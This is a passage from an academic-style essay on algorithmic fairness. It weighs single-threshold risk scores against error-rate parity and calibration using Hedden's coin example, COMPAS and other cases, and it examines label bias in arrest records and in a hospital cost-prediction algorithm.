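These replies make premise 1 more plausible but put premise 4 in doubt. If rights matter because of their long-run effects on security, a utility function that leaves out long-run effects, such as the immediate utility of Corbett-Davies and colleagues, cannot be used to decide when to override them. A consequentialist could defend parity on the same grounds, as a rule that maintains trust in the courts, but would need evidence that it does.

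### Consequentialism as a critique of fairness criteria

Card and Smith (2020), in *On Consequentialism and Fairness*, use consequentialism mainly to find out what fairness criteria leave out. They write the value of an action as

Σ γᵗ × E[v(state of the world at time t + 1)], added up over t = 0, 1, 2, and so on.

Here v is the value of a state of the world, E is an average over what might happen, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that determines how much the future counts. People can agree on the formula and still disagree about v, the probabilities, or γ. Premises 2 and 3 concern v. Premise 4 partly concerns γ, since a γ of 0 removes everything except the immediate consequences.

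Some fairness criteria, such as a ban on using group membership as an input, do not depend on outcomes. Card and Smith compare these to the rules of deontological ethics, which forbid or require certain actions whatever the results. Demographic parity, error-rate parity and calibration appear closer to consequentialism because they depend on what happens to people. But they cover only the people the institution is deciding about, give the future no weight, and treat one statistic as the only thing of moral value. A bank that approves equal shares of two groups could help poor communities build businesses or lead people into debts that ruin them, and its approval rates would be the same in either case.

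Immediate utility avoids some of this criticism because it counts the victims of crime as well as defendants and weighs two kinds of harm against each other. But it also sets γ to 0, so Card and Smith's objection to ignoring the future applies to the single threshold as much as to parity. Their critique is strongest against someone who treats a parity criterion as a complete account of right and wrong, and most supporters of parity could answer that it is one requirement among several.

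Card and Smith list many difficulties with consequentialism and do not claim that it is the correct theory. There is no accepted way to compare one person's well-being with another's. A simple sum of well-being is the same for an equal distribution as for a very unequal one with the same total. Distant effects are hard to predict, and working out the best action itself takes time and resources. They conclude that no single v could be acceptable to everyone, and that arguing for a particular one is a political act.

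Card and Smith therefore disagree sharply with Mill, who expected utility to end disputes about justice. They think an appeal to utility leads to another dispute, about what to value. They recommend seeking a wide range of opinions on that question and considering whether to use an automated system at all. They also suggest concentrating on the worst-off, because additional resources usually do more good for those who have little. The court's utility function doesn't give the worst-off priority, since it subtracts the same amount for every detention.

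### Holding everyone to the same standard

Supporters of the single threshold have a second defence, which does not depend on consequences. In 2017, Corbett-Davies and colleagues argued that the rule maximizes public safety and also satisfies an important idea of equality, because everyone faces the same standard whatever their race. These are separate advantages, since a rule can have one without the other.

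Corbett-Davies and colleagues mention a defendant who is the only person looking after her children. Detaining her arguably does more harm than detaining someone without children. Suppose the harm is 0.7 in her case and 0.5 in everyone else's, and that she and another defendant both have a risk of 0.6. To maximize utility, the court should release her and detain the other defendant. If the same standard means the same risk cutoff, the court should treat them alike.

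A defender could answer that the court applies one standard to both of them, which is to detain people when the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm. But this is just the instruction to maximize utility, so it adds nothing to the first defence. Almost any rule can be described as a single standard. A court that detained the riskiest fifth of each racial group could also say that it applied one standard to everybody. Objecting to that rule requires a theory of fairness that explains why a court may treat defendants differently because of their risk but not because of their race.

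The same-standard defence is a version of what economists call horizontal equity, the principle that people in the same situation should receive the same treatment. Kaplow and Shavell list horizontal equity among the non-welfarist principles that their theorem rules out. Anyone who uses the theorem against error-rate parity therefore cannot also argue, as an independent reason for the single threshold, that it holds everyone to the same standard.

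A case in which parity costs very little can show which defence people rely on. Equal screening rates for diabetes would cost less than $3 per adult in either group. Many people would still object to giving Asian American and white patients different cutoffs to equalize the rates, and they would probably object about as strongly if the cost were zero. They would object mainly because they want a common standard for both groups.

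Many people think it is unfair to treat two equally risky people differently because of their race, and group-specific cutoffs are hard to justify to the person who does worse under them. This may be a good reason against such cutoffs, but someone who relies on it has taken a side in the dispute between fairness principles and has not used utility to settle it. Similarly, the point that American courts would probably apply strict scrutiny to racial cutoffs appeals to constitutional law, not to welfare.

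### From public safety to consequentialism

In the 2017 paper, Corbett-Davies and colleagues assumed that policymakers want to maximize a particular kind of utility, without arguing for premise 1. They first asked how much fairness constraints would reduce that utility, and then examined the racial disparities that result from pursuing public safety with a single threshold. They thought that the common standard and the constitutional rule strengthened the case for a single threshold, but wrote that it was unclear which course was best in any given situation.

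Corbett-Davies and colleagues stated the position more explicitly in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2023). They recommend a consequentialist approach and contrast it with "axiomatic" ones that start from a formal definition of fairness. They want designers to treat fairness as a policy goal and to face the trade-offs directly. They were also responding to attempts to put formal criteria into law, such as a failed 2019 Idaho bill that would have required equal error rates across groups in pretrial risk assessments.

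The main new example from Corbett-Davies and colleagues is college admissions. Suppose everyone involved wants students who are both academically prepared and diverse, but they disagree about how to balance the two. Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove that several common fairness criteria almost always lead to a policy that is "strongly Pareto dominated", which means that there is another feasible policy that everyone involved would prefer. A college that adopted such a criterion could end up with a class that was both less diverse and less prepared than it could have had. Under one prominent definition of fairness, it would have to admit all applicants with the same probability, whatever their qualifications.

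This result differs from making everyone worse off in Kaplow and Shavell's sense. The people who agree are judging the whole class, and an applicant who gets a place only under the dominated policy has good reason to prefer that policy. The result also depends on what the utility functions include. Someone who valued the fairness criterion itself would not be among the people who all prefer the alternative.

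The admissions example also weakens the link between premise 1 and the single threshold. Corbett-Davies and colleagues distinguish it from diabetes screening, where people broadly agree on what is valuable, there is no practical limit on the number of tests, and the value of a policy is the sum of its value to each patient. A college has a limited number of places and may care about the composition of the class. If it values diversity, it may do best with different cutoffs for different groups, even though it rejects parity as a constraint.

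## Whether unequal error rates are unfair in themselves

A court that values equal error rates for their own sake has a reason to move away from the single threshold. It loses that reason if unequal error rates are not unfair in themselves. Corbett-Davies and colleagues suggested in 2018 that the impossibility theorems mainly reveal conflicts between criteria that were already problematic. If error-rate parity is one of these criteria, the court faces no dilemma and can use a calibrated score with one cutoff, accepting the gap in error rates. Much of the philosophical debate on this question concerns a thought experiment about coins.

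### People, coins and rooms

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, imagines people who each receive a coin labelled with its exact chance of landing heads and then go at random to room A or room B. A program uses the number on each person's coin as their score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5. In his numerical example, each room holds 20 people, and the coins land heads exactly as often as the labels imply.

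| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 labelled 0.75, 8 labelled 0.125 | 10 labelled 0.6, 10 labelled 0.4 |
| Coins that land heads | 9 + 1 = 10 | 6 + 4 = 10 |
| Average score, people whose coin lands heads | 0.6875 | 0.52 |
| Average score, people whose coin lands tails | 0.3125 | 0.48 |
| False positive rate | 3/10 | 4/10 |
| False negative rate | 1/10 | 4/10 |
| Heads, among those predicted heads | 9/12 | 6/10 |
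| Tails, among those predicted tails | 7/8 | 6/10 |
| False positive rate divided by false negative rate | 3 | 1 |
| Wrong predictions, among everyone | 4/20 | 8/20 |
| Predicted heads, among everyone | 12/20 | 10/20 |
| Predicted heads divided by actual heads | 1.2 | 1 |

Hedden considers eleven statistical criteria. Ten of them each require equality between the rooms on one of the last ten lines, and the rooms differ on all ten, so only calibration within groups holds. Yet the program seems perfectly fair. It uses the one relevant fact about each person, no other program could predict better, and anyone who moved to the other room with the same coin would get the same prediction.

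These gaps are another example of inframarginality, since they arise because room A contains clear cases and room B contains close ones. The base rates are equal, so the theorems do not make the gaps unavoidable. The example violates predictive parity as well as error-rate parity, so it counts against both Northpointe's defence of COMPAS and ProPublica's complaint.

A condition is not necessary for fairness if even one fair program violates it, so Hedden needs only one example, and it doesn't have to be realistic. His conclusion concerns predictions rather than the decisions people base on them, and it covers only unfairness to individuals because of the group they belong to. Calibration is the only criterion the example doesn't rule out as necessary, but the example gives no positive argument for it. Hedden also accepts that unequal error rates may be some evidence of unfairness.

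He goes further in a footnote, arguing that because the program is perfectly fair, violating the ten criteria is not even slightly unfair. That seems right for the coins, but violating them could still matter in other settings.

The rooms are very unlike most social groups. If these 40 people were split at random into two rooms of 20, the chance of exactly this split would be about one in 138 billion. Anyone who found such a difference between two real groups would suspect a cause other than chance. Hedden acknowledges that race, unlike room assignment, affects people's circumstances and behaviour and has been a basis for oppression.

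The program still seems fair when its predictions have consequences. If everyone predicted heads had to pay $100, people whose coins landed tails would pay more often in room B than in room A, but each would pay because of their coin rather than their room.

### What a false positive rate measures

Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, argues that equality of false positive rates "does not track anything about fairness." In a passage that Hu (2024) quotes in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, Long writes that people whom a court wrongly flags can complain about the error, but they cannot use their group's false positive rate to show that they faced a higher risk because of their group.

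In the coin example, Room B's false positive rate of 40 percent describes the mix of people in the room. It is not any individual's chance of a wrong prediction if their coin lands tails, because the program always predicts heads for a person with a 0.6 coin and never for a person with a 0.4 coin.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* distinguishes comparative complaints, which depend on how other people fare, from non-comparative ones. A man in jail who would not have reoffended has a non-comparative complaint, whatever happens to the other group. Error-rate parity does not necessarily help him, since in the invented population the best rule under parity leaves every decision in group A unchanged and detains 241 more people in group B.

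Someone could reply that a false positive rate is not meant to measure an individual's risk. If a court wrongly jails a third of the harmless defendants in one community and a tenth in another, the first community loses more parents and wages. This is a good reason to care about the gap, but only because of what detention does to people. The same gap would not matter if the predictions harmed no one. Hedden similarly argues that whether violating a fairness criterion hurts a group depends on the payoffs, so a violation cannot be unfair in every case.

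### Unequal errors as evidence

In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, Hellman (2020) argues that a difference between groups in the ratio of false positives to false negatives is not itself unfair, but gives an important reason to suspect unfairness. She focuses on this ratio because equal predictive accuracy concerns what a court should believe about a defendant, whereas fairness usually concerns what the court does. A court that errs on the side of detention for one group and on the side of release for another may care less about wrongly jailing members of the first.

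In Broward County, COMPAS produced about three false positives for every two false negatives among Black defendants, and about three for every four among white defendants. Hellman is referring to this kind of difference.

The distinction between belief and action doesn't by itself support equal error rates. If two defendants are equally likely to reoffend and detention would harm them equally, the same belief justifies the same action. The coin example also shows that the ratio can mislead. It is 3 in room A and 1 in room B, although the program applies the same cutoff to both rooms and so gives the two kinds of error the same relative weight. But one misleading case does not refute a claim about evidence.

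A small change to the coins strengthens her case. Suppose room B contains ten coins with a true chance of 0.75 and ten with a true chance of 0.25, but their labels have worn down, so the program can only sort them roughly, as follows.

| Score in room B | Coins with a true chance of 0.75 | Coins with a true chance of 0.25 | Heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 7 | 3 | 5.25 + 0.75 = 6 of 10 |
| 0.4 | 3 | 7 | 2.25 + 1.75 = 4 of 10 |

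The scores are still calibrated, and every figure for room B in the first table stays the same, but the prediction a person gets can now depend on their room. In room A, where the labels are legible, everyone with a 0.75 coin gets a prediction of heads. In room B, three of the ten people with such a coin get a prediction of tails.

As with the malicious official's scores, an auditor who sees only scores and outcomes cannot tell this room from Hedden's original room B. This supports both Hellman's view that unequal error rates are a reason to investigate and Hedden's view that they don't establish unfairness. Someone who knew about the worn labels would want to restore them rather than equalize the error rates by making worse predictions in room A. Hellman notes that more accurate algorithms would reduce the unfairness, and argues that American law allows more use of race for this purpose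 than many designers assume.

### People are not coins

In *People are not coins*, Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022) accept Hedden's verdict on the coins but deny that it carries over to COMPAS. Anyone can find a coin's chance of landing heads by tossing it many times, but a court has to estimate a defendant's risk from what similar defendants did, because it cannot release the same defendant many times.

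Several philosophers think people have a right to be treated as individuals rather than judged by statistics about their group. A car insurer, for example, could set a woman's premium from her own driving record or from the records of other people of her age and sex. In the second case, she pays for what other people did. Other reasons can outweigh this right. An emergency doctor should use group statistics if they make a patient more likely to survive.

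Viganò and colleagues infer that predictions based on other people's data need a justification, which will usually be their overall benefit. They suggest that this benefit may be enough only if the harm from mistakes falls proportionately on different groups. Equalized odds might make the harm proportionate. If so, equalized odds could be necessary for fairness in a court even though it is unnecessary in the coin example.

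This shows a gap in any argument that applies conclusions about the coins directly to COMPAS, but it does less to show that equal error rates are required. Viganò and colleagues do not define "proportionate" or claim to know which criterion would secure it. Equalizing error rates also seems a poor remedy for the wrong that they describe, because a defendant whom the court judges by other people's records would still have the same complaint. If the court equalizes the rates by using separate cutoffs for each race, his treatment depends even more on his group.

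A variant of the coin case tests their distinction. Suppose someone had found the labels by tossing a thousand other coins from the same mint, and the labels were still correct. The program would make the same predictions, with the same errors. People might dislike having their coins judged from tosses of other coins, but this complaint would be equally strong in both rooms.

Hedden also has a version without coins, which works for any algorithm whose scores match each person's probability of reoffending. The people it scores are assigned to two rooms at random. The error rates may differ between the rooms, but nobody would have been treated unfairly because of their room. Such an algorithm could have learned from other people's data, so the more important difference between COMPAS and the coins may be one Hedden mentions, that race affects people's lives in ways that a room does not.

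### Criteria that might not conflict

Other philosophers have tried to keep part of both positions by changing the criteria. In *Causal models and algorithmic fairness*, Beigang (2023) applies equalized odds and predictive parity to matched groups. Matching is a method from causal inference that compares people who are alike except for the characteristic under study, such as race. Beigang argues that the modified criteria no longer conflict.

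In the invented population, the court could match people by their true risk, comparing 200 people at a risk of 0.1, 300 at 0.3 and 200 at 0.6 from each group. With a cutoff of 0.5, both groups then have a false positive rate of 17 percent and a false negative rate of 48 percent, and 60 percent of the people detained in each group would have reoffended. The original false positive rates were 33.9 and 10.8 percent, and matching removes this gap without changing any of the court's decisions.

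The coin predictions also pass the matching test, because people with the same kind of coin would get the same prediction even if they were in different rooms. In Hedden's example, however, the rooms have no kind of coin in common, so nobody in one room can be matched with anyone in the other.

If the groups are matched on true risk, the single cutoff passes, so this approach gives the court no reason to abandon it. Deciding what else to match on is difficult. Matching defendants on prior arrests treats a difference in arrests as legitimate, even if it reflects where the police patrol. Matching may also leave base rates unequal. For example, Asian American and white adults of the same age and body mass index have different rates of diabetes, so the theorems would still apply to groups matched only on those features.

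In 2022, Benjamin Eva proposed replacing calibration with a criterion called base-rate tracking. It requires the difference between two groups' average scores to equal the difference between their base rates. In the coin example, the average score and the base rate are both 0.5 in each room, so the program passes. Any strictly calibrated score also passes, because its average in each group equals that group's base rate.

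The criterion can detect a scale that exaggerates differences in risk. Suppose that, in both groups, people with a risk of 0.5 get a score of 0.9 and people with a risk of 0.4 get a score of 0.1. These scores meet the weaker form of calibration, which requires that people with the same score have the outcome equally often in each group. If 80 percent of one group and 20 percent of the other have the higher score, their average scores are 0.74 and 0.26, but their base rates are 0.48 and 0.42. A judge who took the scores at face value would greatly overestimate the difference between the groups. *Reevaluating COMPAS* examines COMPAS in light of Eva's argument that the weaker form of calibration is not sufficient for fairness.

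But base-rate tracking still conflicts with equal errors, as Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds*, proved. A group with base rate p has an average score of yp + x(1 − p), as in the theorem about calibrated scores. If the averages for positives (y) and negatives (x) are the same in groups A and B, then

average score in A − average score in B = (y − x) × (base rate in A − base rate in B).

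Base-rate tracking requires the left side to equal the difference in base rates. If the base rates differ, y − x must be 1, so prediction is perfect.

In *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, Nielsen and Stewart (2024) avoid the conflict with a weaker condition called Spanning, which requires each group's base rate to lie between the lowest and highest scores in that group. The coins meet it, since the base rate of 0.5 lies between 0.125 and 0.75 in one group and between 0.4 and 0.6 in the other. Spanning follows from calibration and is compatible with equalized odds in nontrivial cases. However, a program that gave everyone a score of 0 or 1 at random would satisfy both Spanning and equalized odds. Spanning may be worth requiring, but a court would need much more before it could rely on a score.

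### Whether fairness requires calibration

If fairness required calibration but not equal error rates, the conflict described by the theorems would be resolved in favor of calibration. Hedden finds calibration intuitively compelling because, he argues, without it the same score would be evidence of different probabilities depending on a person's group. He adds that fairness may require only the weaker form of calibration, in which case the further requirement that the outcome rate match the score would be a matter of accuracy rather than fairness. The exaggerated scale complicates this distinction, since an inaccuracy that is the same for everyone with a given score can still distort the comparison between groups.

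Calibration can also conflict with ignoring group membership. Hedden imagines coins without labels, where every coin in room A has a 0.1 chance of landing heads and every coin in room B a 0.3 chance. The only way to calibrate the scores within each room is to base them on the room. He is inclined to keep calibration and give up the requirement to ignore the room, but grants that this may be a true dilemma.

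Eva's argument against calibration uses the example of an algorithm that scores drivers by their credit. The example, which Hu reproduces, has four groups of equal size.

| Driver | True accident risk | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Young, good credit | 3.75% | 5% |
| Young, bad credit | 3.75% | 10% |
| Old, good credit | 2.5% | 5% |
| Old, bad credit | 5% | 10% |

Old drivers with a score of 5 percent have a lower risk than young drivers with the same score, and old drivers with a score of 10 percent have a higher risk, so calibration fails. Eva thinks the algorithm is fair to both age groups because the errors offset each other. Hu is not convinced, and her objection seems right. Credit does not help predict accidents among young drivers, yet those with bad credit get twice the score of those with good credit. An old driver with good credit gains nothing when the algorithm underestimates the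 risk of old drivers with bad credit.

Hu also thinks that calibration guarantees less than its defenders suppose when they say, as they often do, that calibrated scores "mean the same thing" for everyone. Each person belongs to many groups, and the outcome may have a different frequency in each, a difficulty known in probability theory as the reference class problem. In her example, an algorithm gives a score of 8 to Emily, a white woman aged 20. Among people with that score, the outcome occurs for 80 percent of white people, 80 percent of 20-year-olds, 67.5 percent of women and 70 percent of white women aged 20. The algorithm is calibrated by race and by age, but that does not settle which figure applies to Emily.

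COMPAS has the same problem, since it is roughly calibrated by race but not by sex. Calibrating the scores for more groups would help, but only a perfect predictor can be calibrated for every possible group. For any other predictor, one could define a group of exactly the people it gets wrong. Hu concludes that calibration cannot guarantee consistent treatment of individuals, though she leaves open whether it matters for some other reason. Her criticism also applies to base-rate tracking and to any other attempt to infer fairness to one person from a group average. The coins avoid the problem because each label gives the one probability that matters.

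Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, understand fairness as the absence of discrimination. They argue that a failure of calibration and unequal error rates are each unfair in some cases but not in others, so a verdict on one example does not generalize. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, observes that people do not usually think a lack of calibration makes an ordinary hiring process unfairly biased, and sees no obvious reason to judge algorithms differently.

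These arguments weaken calibration as a principle of fairness, but they do little to weaken the case for a single threshold. That case relies on good risk estimates because a court with bad estimates detains the wrong people. A court can therefore want calibrated scores even if fairness does not require them.

### Choosing between one threshold and equal error rates

Long thinks the court in the invented population has no reason to change its threshold just because the false positive rates differ. Hedden agrees that this difference does not make the scores unfair, but he does not defend a single threshold. He says that using different thresholds for different groups might be unfair, but also lists it among possible remedies for injustice elsewhere in society.

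Hedden compares a fair algorithm to a congestion charge that falls heavily on poor drivers. A city can cut their taxes instead of exempting them from the charge, and so reduce both traffic and inequality. Similarly, it may be better to leave a fair algorithm alone and address injustice through other policies. He accepts that if those policies are politically impossible, there can be good reason to modify the algorithm or stop using it. That decision would depend on the consequences, and his argument about coins does not settle it.

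Under Hellman's view, the court should investigate unequal error rates before it changes anything. In Broward County, ProPublica applied the same cutoff to both races, so different cutoffs cannot explain the difference in errors. The court would need to check whether the scores were equally informative, and arrests equally good evidence of reoffending, for both groups. If the data were worse for one group, collecting better data would help its members more directly than releasing or detaining people to equalize error rates.

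A defender of equal error rates can accept the coin case and still argue that courts are different, as Viganò and colleagues do. But the defender must then explain why fairness to defendants requires equal error rates even when the court can achieve them only by detaining more people who would not reoffend. This is easiest to explain when errors add to an existing disadvantage or when one group's records are less reliable, but then the complaint is about the harm or the records, and it could be justified even if the error rates were equal. *Fairness and Machine Fairness* similarly warns that equalized odds can miss unfairness when a protected characteristic affects people's qualifications.

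## What the predicted outcome measures

The second premise of the welfare argument is that the recorded outcome is the one that matters. A court wants to prevent crimes, but the models built for courts usually learn to predict arrests, and the estimates for Broward County also counted arrests. If arrests reflect crime less accurately in one group than in another, a problem researchers call label bias, a single threshold on the risk of arrest may not do the most good.

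### Arrests and offences

Suppose a defendant would commit a crime with probability q if released. Let r be the chance that someone who commits a crime is arrested, and w the chance that the police arrest someone who has not committed one. The risk of arrest is then

q × r + (1 − q) × w.

If r and w are the same for everybody and r is larger than w, the risk of arrest rises with q. Arrest risk may badly underestimate crime, but it ranks defendants in the right order, so some cutoff on arrest risk corresponds to the cutoff the court wants on q.

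Differences between groups cause a bigger problem. Suppose w is zero, and r is 80 percent in one neighbourhood and 40 percent in another. A court that detains everyone with an arrest risk of at least 0.32 then applies a different cutoff in each neighbourhood to the outcome it cares about. It detains people from the first neighbourhood if q is at least 0.4, and people from the second only if q is at least 0.8.

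Better prediction of arrests can make this worse. If the two neighbourhoods are otherwise alike, a model that ignores where people live gives the same score to people with the same q. Adding neighbourhood as an input improves its predictions of arrest and creates the disparity.

Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, describe a similar problem in lending. Some credit records count only loans from formal institutions. Immigrant communities have historically relied more on informal lending, so these records can understate how reliably their members repay.

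There is good evidence that arrests in the United States are skewed by race, but less agreement about how much. Cofone (2025), in *The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI*, cites a meta-analysis in which police were consistently more likely to arrest Black suspects than white ones. Some criminologists estimate that a Black suspect is more than twice as likely to be arrested, while others estimate a gap of 9 to 22 percent. These figures describe suspects in general, so they do not show how inaccurate the risk scores of particular defendants in Broward County are.

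### Health spending and illness

A hospital can check its labels more easily than a court can. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial algorithm that health systems use to find patients for programmes offering dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The industry estimates that such tools score about 200 million Americans a year. The researchers had the algorithm's scores, medical records and insurance claims for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015.

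The algorithm used the previous year's claims, but not race, to predict how much each patient's care would cost. The hospital automatically put forward patients at or above the 97th percentile of the score for the programme. It referred others above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who considered whether the programme would help them.

The score was well calibrated by race as a prediction of cost. In the top 5 percent of scores, Black patients later cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. But Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients. They also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

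These findings are compatible because caring for Black patients costs about $1,800 a year less than caring for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including the difficulty of getting to appointments on a low income, distrust of the health system, and the way doctors treat Black patients. An algorithm that predicts cost accurately therefore underestimates how ill Black patients are.

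An audit for calibration, predictive parity or error-rate parity could miss this problem if it used cost as the outcome. These criteria all compare predictions with the label, so any flaw in the label carries over to their results. The same applies to the original COMPAS dispute, in which ProPublica and Northpointe both used arrests as the outcome.

To measure the effect of the label, the researchers trained three new models on the same data, changing only what each model predicted. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3 percent, using data held back from training.

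| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label from total cost to chronic conditions raised the share of Black patients from 14.1 to 26.7 percent. The study's best-known figures, an increase from 17.7 to 46.5 percent, come from a different exercise. The researchers started with the patients the commercial algorithm selected and replaced healthier white patients with sicker Black patients until those at the margin were equally ill. These swaps use patients' actual health in the year the score is meant to predict, which nobody knows in advance, so the increase measures the size of the disparity, not what a hospital could achieve by retraining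 its model.

Doctors corrected only a little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2 percent of those who enrolled, compared with the 18.3 percent expected if enrolment had been random among people with similar scores. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level would have raised the share to 26.9 percent.

Chronic conditions are also an imperfect label. The hospital wants to enrol the patients who would benefit most and assumes that these are the patients with the greatest needs. But a very ill patient may gain less from an extra nurse than one whose illness is easier to control. Testing the assumption would require estimates of how much the programme helps different patients, which their costs and diagnoses don't provide.

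### The invented population with a faulty label

We can use the invented population to calculate how a faulty label affects utility. Until now, its recorded risks have been correct. Suppose instead that the police arrest some members of A who have committed no crime the court cares about, so the 500 people with a recorded risk of 0.6 have a true risk of only 0.45. All other recorded risks are still correct, and c is still 0.5.

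Detaining one of these 500 people now loses 0.05 units, although the court thinks it gains 0.1. With a single threshold on recorded risk, the court loses 25 units in A and gains 20 in B, for a total of −5. Under predictive equality, the court detains only 159 of the 500, so it loses 8 units in A and the total is about 12. If the court knew the true risks, it would detain nobody in A, and the total would be 20.

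So the constraint yields more true utility than the uncorrected threshold, and correcting the label yields more than either. But the result depends on which constraint is imposed and how the label is wrong. The second column of figures below is for a different error, in which A's recorded risks are correct but the police miss many crimes in B, so the 300 people there with a recorded risk of 0.3 have a true risk of 0.55. The court uses the recorded risks to choose every rule except the last, and the table gives each rule's true utility.

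| Rule | A's 0.6 is really 0.45 | B's 0.3 is really 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| Single threshold on recorded risk | −5 | 70 |
| Predictive equality | 12 | 36 |
| Equal false negative rates | 4 | 52 |
| Demographic parity | 10 | 40 |
| Error-rate parity | −55 | 82 |
| Single threshold on true risk | 20 | 85 |

Predictive equality helps when the records exaggerate some people's risk, because it happens to release those people. It does harm when the records understate some people's risk, whereas error-rate parity helps in that case by detaining them. Both errors make A look riskier relative to B than it is, so knowing which group the records disadvantage isn't enough to choose the right constraint.

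The size of the error matters too. If the true risk of the 500 people in A were 0.55, the records would still be biased against them, but detaining them would be worthwhile. The single threshold on recorded risk would yield 45 units of utility, and predictive equality would yield 28. Group size also matters. If A had twice as many members, the court would satisfy predictive equality by detaining more people in B, as in the original calculation. With the first error, this would reduce utility from −30 to −79.

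A rule can also equalize error rates on the recorded outcome without equalizing them on the true one. With the first error, the rule that equalizes the recorded false positive rates produces false positive rates on the true outcome of 13 percent in A and 11 percent in B. The best rule produces rates of 0 and 11 percent on the true outcome, so it violates predictive equality even when the label is right.

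### Constraints that make decisions more accurate

Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, identified conditions under which the equal opportunity constraint fully corrects for biased data. This fairness constraint requires each group to have the same true positive rate, and therefore the same false negative rate. Their argument can be illustrated with a company that trains a model on a manager's past assessments of job applicants.

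Suppose there are 600 applicants from an advantaged group and 200 from a disadvantaged one. Half of each group have strong applications. In both groups, 80 percent of the strong applicants and 20 percent of the weak ones would do the job well. The manager assesses the advantaged group correctly but wrongly rates a random half of the good candidates in the disadvantaged group as bad.

| Rule | Mistakes according to the manager's ratings | True mistakes |
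|---|---|---|
| Hire strong applicants from both groups | 190 | 160 |
| Hire strong applicants from the advantaged group only | 170 | 220 |
| Hire nobody | 350 | 400 |

A model that minimizes recorded mistakes would use the second rule. Only 40 of the disadvantaged group's 100 strong applicants have good ratings, so rejecting all 100 produces fewer recorded mistakes than hiring them. Equal opportunity rules this out, because the company would hire 80 percent of the highly rated candidates in one group and none in the other. The company could satisfy the constraint by hiring nobody, but this would add many recorded mistakes in the larger group. Of the remaining options, the first rule makes the fewest recorded mistakes, and it also makes the fewest actual mistakes.

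The first rule satisfies the constraint even on the biased data because the manager's errors are random among good candidates. The 50 people in the disadvantaged group with good ratings are a representative sample of the 100 who deserve them, and 80 percent of both the 50 and the 100 have strong applications. Among people with bad ratings, however, the company hires 40 percent of the disadvantaged group and 20 percent of the advantaged group under this rule, so equalized odds would forbid it even though it is the best rule.

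Blum and Stangl prove that, with unlimited data, equal opportunity recovers the best rule if the disadvantaged group makes up no more than a quarter of the population and fewer than a third of people's true outcomes differ from what that rule predicts. This holds as long as the manager does not misjudge all the good candidates. It also holds if some of the group's candidates are missing from the data at random, even when good ones go missing more often than bad ones. Demographic parity can fail in that case, because the best rule no longer selects the same share of each group's remaining candidates.

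But the theorem assumes that the two groups have equal true base rates and that the best rule is equally reliable in each. Blum and Stangl acknowledge that the first assumption lets them avoid the impossibility results and may be unrealistic in some settings. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the result to other kinds of data, but the most accurate rule must still satisfy the constraint before the data are biased. The invented population does not meet this condition, so equal false negative rates recover only part of the lost utility.

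Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019), in *Unlocking Fairness*, tested the idea by simulation. They needed data with both true and biased labels, so they generated some. They also used the COMPAS records, treating the recorded arrests as the truth and then adding bias. They trained several models, some of which aimed for demographic parity. The fairer models often looked less accurate when measured against the biased labels, but they were more accurate when measured against the true ones, and their advantage grew with the amount of bias.

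In these tests, the true outcome was equally common in both groups. The researchers had to remove some cases from the COMPAS records to achieve this. When they kept the original difference in base rates, parity reduced accuracy at first and improved it only after they added enough label bias. Wick and colleagues admit that their argument may appear to beg the question, since it assumes that the truth is fair. They answer that a fair model can still be inaccurate, as a random one would be. According to the NeurIPS decision on *Unlocking Fairness* (2019), reviewers accepted the paper for its ideas, although they found the experiments lacking.

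Cofone, a law professor, concludes more broadly from the problem of biased labels that the general trade-off between fairness and accuracy is a myth. He thinks a real trade-off requires three conditions: the fairness criterion must not itself incorporate accuracy, the label must closely track what the decision maker wants to predict, and the label must be unbiased. One of his few examples that could meet all three is a model that detects skin cancer using labels from biopsies. Requiring it to diagnose cancer equally often in light-skinned and dark-skinned patients would cause errors if the disease is more common in one group.

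The last two conditions are important because a loss of accuracy on a biased label need not be a loss on the outcome that matters. Anyone who cites the accuracy lost to a constraint should therefore also defend the label. The first condition is mistaken. Cofone argues that equalized odds cannot conflict with accuracy because it is defined in terms of accuracy, but error rates can be equal across groups and still be high. In the original invented population, where the label is correct, the single threshold classifies 73 percent of people correctly, while the best rule under equalized odds classifies only 68 percent correctly.

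Cofone also concedes in a footnote that a constraint may correct too little or too much, depending on the sizes of the constraint and the bias. This does not weaken his case against a universal trade-off, but it makes a constraint an unreliable way to correct a biased label.

### Correcting the label

Corbett-Davies and colleagues agree that biased labels are a serious problem but disagree about the solution. They argue that designers should carefully define and measure what they are predicting, and that imposing a formal fairness criterion does not generally make up for measuring it badly. The invented population supports their argument, because a single threshold on true risk maximizes true utility and no fairness constraint can increase it further, regardless of errors in the records.

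Correcting the label reduced the disparity in the hospital study. The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a label that combined health with cost, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. The excess fell by 84 percent, to 7,758. Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that label bias can be fixed without new statistical methods, though finding a good label takes knowledge of the field and repeated experiments.

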